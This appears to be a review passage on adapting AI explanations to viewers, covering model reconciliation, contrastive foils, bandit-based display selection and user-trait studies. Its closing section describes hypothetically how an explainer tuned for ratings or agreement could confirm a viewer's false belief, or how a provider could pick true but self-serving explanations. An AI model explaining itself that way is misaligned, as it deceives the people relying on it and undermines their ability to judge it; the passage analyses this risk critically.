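In an invented example, a robot's supervisor has an old map of a building that shows a north corridor that takes 4 minutes, a middle corridor that takes 6, and a south corridor closed off by a wall. An earthquake has blocked the north and middle corridors and broken the wall, so the robot takes the south corridor, which takes 9 minutes. The earthquake also opened a gap in a storeroom that would have been a 5-minute shortcut if rubble hadn't blocked its far end.

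The robot could report all five changes. If it mentioned only the broken wall, she would see that the plan could work but not why it was the best. The smallest complete explanation is the three changes to the corridors. If she had asked "Why not the north corridor?", the robot could have answered with just one change.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the viewer learns more. Suppose the robot mentions the gap in the storeroom while explaining a later trip. The supervisor still doesn't know about the rubble behind the gap, so the 9-minute route now looks like a mistake. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation "monotonic" if later explanations can't overturn it in this way, but they didn't test such explanations.

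To test whether people explain plans this way, a study had 22 people play the robot and explain 12 plans each by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. Those who only had to show that the plan was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference. Those who also had to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest complete explanation. People could select the relevant corrections, but in this study they usually did so only when asked. The maps had few differences and nobody was short of time, so there was little reason to leave anything out.

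In a second study, 27 people played the supervisor and judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgment and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations were usually right, even on maps where the explanation showed only that the route would work. Someone who simply trusted the robot would instead have called every route the best. People also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already the best one on their own map. A viewer can have all the right facts and still not see what follows from them, in which case correcting her facts won't help.

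The robot had a large advantage over an explainer for an image classifier. The experimenters had given the participants the wrong maps, so the errors the robot had to correct were known exactly.

### Working with an unknown viewer

A viewer's question can reveal part of what she doesn't know. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) gives the example of a Mars rover that returns to its lander before sampling a rock. Its operator asks why it didn't go straight to the rock. The rover needs its battery above 75% to take the sample, so it has to recharge at the lander first. The operator may be unaware of up to four facts about the rover's battery and storage, but the rover has no information about which ones. Her question narrows down the possibilities, because she wouldn't have suggested the direct route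 if she had known about the 75% rule.

The rover then needs an explanation that would work for anyone who might have asked her question. It can plan for the least informed of these people, since in this framework a new fact can only rule out plans. Explaining the 75% rule is enough, even if the operator is also unaware of the other three facts. When a viewer names several foils, the explainer needs the smallest set of facts that rules out all of them. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that finding this set is computationally hard, so they also investigate approximations.

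Planning for the least informed viewer works only if viewers lack information but believe nothing false. Sreedharan and colleagues limited their method to this case. It doesn't cover a birdwatcher who thinks a classifier relies on the beak when it really relies on a garden feeder.

A later method does without any description of the viewer's beliefs. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, used earlier viewers' answers to learn which messages stop a robot's behaviour from seeming odd. Let $\hat{L}(t, m)$ be 1 if the program predicts that step $t$ will make sense to someone who has received the messages $m$, and 0 if not. The explainer chooses the messages that minimise

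$$C(m) + \alpha \sum_t \bigl(1 - \hat{L}(t, m)\bigr)$$

where $C(m)$ is the cost of communicating them and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for each step that still seems odd.

In the experiment, people watched a warehouse robot with a full battery take a fragile box on a detour to a station. The program predicted their reactions with a cross-validation score of 0.935, measured on answers left out of its training. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps seemed odd to anyone, since a program that called every step understandable might also have scored well.

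The program predicted that one message would be enough: fragile boxes need to be inspected at station 1. The formal approach would also have included a message that this box was fragile, but viewers could work that out.

This adapts explanations to a group, because all participants received the same background facts. The researchers dropped seven of their 45 participants for finding nothing odd in the first run, although a system that adapts to individuals would need to recognise such people and explain nothing to them. For more varied viewers, they suggest sorting people into types and using a new viewer's reactions to identify that viewer's type.

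### A predicted mistake as the foil

If an explainer can predict the answer a person would have given, it can use that answer as the foil. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested this with 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI suggested pilates. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. In the contrastive explanation, the AI said that many people would choose resistance training and explained only why pilates was better for flexibility.

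To predict the foil, they trained a model on choices that laypeople had made without help. A second set of weights, $w$, came from an expert's choices. With $g(x,y)$ for how well exercise $y$ suits character $x$ on each dimension, such as intensity or flexibility, the contrast is

$$\Delta = w \circ g(x, y_{\text{fact}}) - w \circ g(x, y_{\text{foil}})$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the dimensions one by one. This is the same kind of subtraction that produces a contrastive saliency map. A language model then turned the dimensions that differed into a paragraph.

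Participants answered five questions alone, 14 with the AI's help, and five more alone. The middle column below is adjusted for how well they did on the first five.

| Explanation | Correct on the last five questions | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% | 58% |
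| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 43% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from a contrast with their predicted mistake than from an ordinary explanation, though the gain of 8 percentage points is less than half a question on a five-question test. A random foil improved scores by only 2 points over the ordinary explanation, which suggests that the choice of foil matters, but the 6-point gap between the two foils narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The test also measured what people had learned about exercise, not whether they could predict the AI's suggestions, so it provides little evidence of how well they understood the AI.

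The human model predicted an average person's choice, so everyone got the same foil. Buçinca and colleagues expect personal models to do better because people's choices varied a lot, but their results don't yet support this. Participants who chose before seeing the AI's answer got a contrast with their own choice, and they learned no more than those who got the average foil. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a personal foil, because the timing of the explanation also differed and participants who had already agreed with the AI saw an ordinary explanation.

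### Trying displays and keeping what works

An explainer can try different displays and see which ones improve a person's results, without modelling what she believes. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, had experts and novices team up with a computer to play Quizbowl, a trivia game. The clues in a Quizbowl question run from obscure to easy, and players can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. Highlighting important words in the question helped most, followed by showing similar past questions and then listing alternative answers.

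For *Learning to Explain Selectively* (2022), Feng and Boyd-Graber built a selector that chose among 20 combinations of displays for each question. It predicted the player's score from the question, the computer's confidence and the player's record so far. Always choosing the display with the best prediction would be a mistake, because the selector would never find out about displays it had hardly tried. It therefore used a bandit algorithm, which in simplified form chooses the display $a$ with the highest value of

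$$\hat{r}_a + \beta\, u_a$$

where $\hat{r}_a$ is the predicted score, $u_a$ is the uncertainty about it, and $\beta$ controls how much the selector explores. Suppose highlights have a predicted score of 0.30 with an uncertainty of 0.02, and similar questions have 0.25 with an uncertainty of 0.10. With $\beta$ at 1 the totals are 0.32 and 0.35, so the selector tries the similar questions.

Twenty experts played 144 questions and 20 crowdworkers played 60. A correct answer was worth 0.3 points halfway through a question but only 0.05 at the end. Both groups did best with the selector. With it, the experts also beat the computer playing alone, while the crowdworkers roughly matched the computer and did only slightly better than when they saw every display. Each of the five conditions had only about four crowdworkers, so differences in ability could account for much of the crowdworkers' results.

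It is also unclear how much the selector adapted to individuals. By the end of the expert games, it ranked the displays overall in the same order as the earlier study: highlights, then similar questions, then alternatives. It took about 60 questions to reach that order, and until then it had ranked the list of alternatives first. The selector may have mostly learned what works for people in general. One could test this by comparing it with a selector that ignores the player's record, or with the best single combination of displays.

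### Traits and beliefs

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) found little support for personalising explanations from a short questionnaire, which would remove the need for 60 questions of practice. In the study, 149 people checked a program that flagged toxic comments, with LIME marking the ten most important words in each comment. The researchers recorded participants' age, gender, previous experience with AI and five personality traits, and compared these with engagement, trust, and perceived and actual understanding. Very few of the characteristics mattered, and only age and openness were related to actual understanding.

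This is good evidence against choosing explanations by personality type, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of personalisation. Everyone in the study saw the same kind of explanation, so the experiment couldn't have detected whether, for example, younger people learn more from highlighted words and older people more from examples. It's also hard to infer what someone believes from their traits. An explainer could know that a birdwatcher is 45 and open to new experiences without knowing whether she confuses sparrows with finches.

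Buçinca and colleagues checked two traits, and one seemed to matter. With the predicted foil, participants who scored high on actively open-minded thinking got 52% of the final questions right, compared with 42% for those who scored low. People who like to weigh several viewpoints may get more from an explanation that compares two answers. The other trait, enjoyment of hard thinking, showed no such difference, so the result needs repeating before anyone designs a system around it.

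### Rewording with a language model

Language models make it easy to write a different explanation for every viewer, but they may add causes that sound right and played no part in the output. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* reduces this risk by having a separate program compute formal explanations of the plan, which the language model then translates into words and a level of detail suited to the user. The framework assumes that each formal explanation answers the question by itself, so the model can select just a few. A saliency map is harder to reduce in this way, because hiding one highlighted region can change what the others seem to mean.

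Two projects on feedback for students check the finished text instead. *iLLuMinaTE* (2024) and *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) use short questions, such as whether the text relies only on the explanation method's results and whether its foil (the alternative it compares the actual outcome with) is relevant to the user. In the 2025 project, both GPT-4o and human experts answer these questions. Checking the text against the method's results can catch an invented cause, but the answer about relevance is a judge's opinion, and a student may have had a different alternative in mind.

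### When a viewer prefers a false belief

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "song sparrow", and an explainer can show a map that highlights the bird or one that highlights the garden feeder. One viewer believes that the classifier uses the bird, but it really uses the feeder. Another viewer suspects the feeder, but her classifier really uses the bird. Both like maps that confirm what they think, and both are more willing to accept the label when the map highlights the bird. The best map then depends on what the explainer is trying to achieve:

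| Aim | Viewer who wrongly trusts the classifier | Viewer who wrongly suspects it |
|---|---|---|
| High ratings | Bird | Feeder |
| Agreement with the label | Bird | Bird |
| Correct belief about the classifier | Feeder | Bird |

The trusting viewer would stay wrong under either of the first two aims. Aiming for agreement happens to produce the right map for the suspicious viewer, so an explainer tested only on viewers like her could seem to work well.

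In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, explanations that served one of these aims did not always serve the others. People who saw a contrast with their own first choice felt less competent, less free and less connected to the AI than those who saw the predicted foil, yet they followed its wrong suggestions just as often. The predicted foil improved learning without changing how often people agreed with the AI. Among people who had AI help, those who felt more connected to the AI and trusted it more also followed more of its wrong suggestions (a correlation of 0.22), but they learned no more (−0.08). A system that adapted to each person by maximising these feelings would probably make people rely on it more without helping them learn more.

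Several of the adaptive methods would also leave the trusting viewer with her false belief. An explainer that showed only what she considers relevant would leave out the feeder. Model reconciliation would give her no explanation, because she expected the answer "sparrow" and her model needs no corrections to make that output look right. The method that learns which messages remove surprise would also give her no explanation, because nothing has surprised her.

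Some definitions don't require an explanation to be true. According to Shvo and colleagues, a statement explains a fact to someone if accepting the statement would lead them to believe the fact without contradicting themselves. Mary could satisfy this definition by telling Tom that the washing machine had leaked, even if it hadn't. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* acknowledges that its method doesn't require the messages to be true, and calls the similarity between generating explanations and generating lies "troubling".

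Chakraborti and colleagues avoid outright falsehoods by taking every correction from the robot's own model. Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness before anything else, which would also remove invented explanations. Neither rule prevents a misleading choice among true explanations. Bove and colleagues warn that when faithful methods disagree, a provider can pick the explanation that suits its own aims. In the earlier loan example, a lender could choose whichever baseline was least likely to make each applicant complain, and every number it showed would still be correct. Requiring the lender to use the same baseline for everyone would prevent this, but the lender would then ignore the comparison that a particular applicant cares about.

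Buçinca and colleagues suggest using contrastive explanations only when the AI is confident. In their experiment, whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was wrong too, and the explanation still supported the AI's choice. People with AI help answered 14% of those questions correctly, compared with 29% for people without it. Their suggestion would help only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

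An explainer could also learn from how well the trusting viewer predicts the classifier's answers, rather than how much she likes the map. For example, she could predict what the classifier would answer if someone covered the feeder. Rewarding the explainer for her correct predictions would encourage it to show her the feeder, even if she liked that map less. This requires test cases that the explainer didn't choose, because otherwise it could pick ones that she would get right without its help.

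The idea of a monotonic explanation suggests that an explainer may leave out details as long as the viewer's conclusion would still hold after she saw what was left out. The map of the bird fails this test because the trusting viewer would change her mind once she learned about the feeder, but a map that left out a faint patch of sky would pass.
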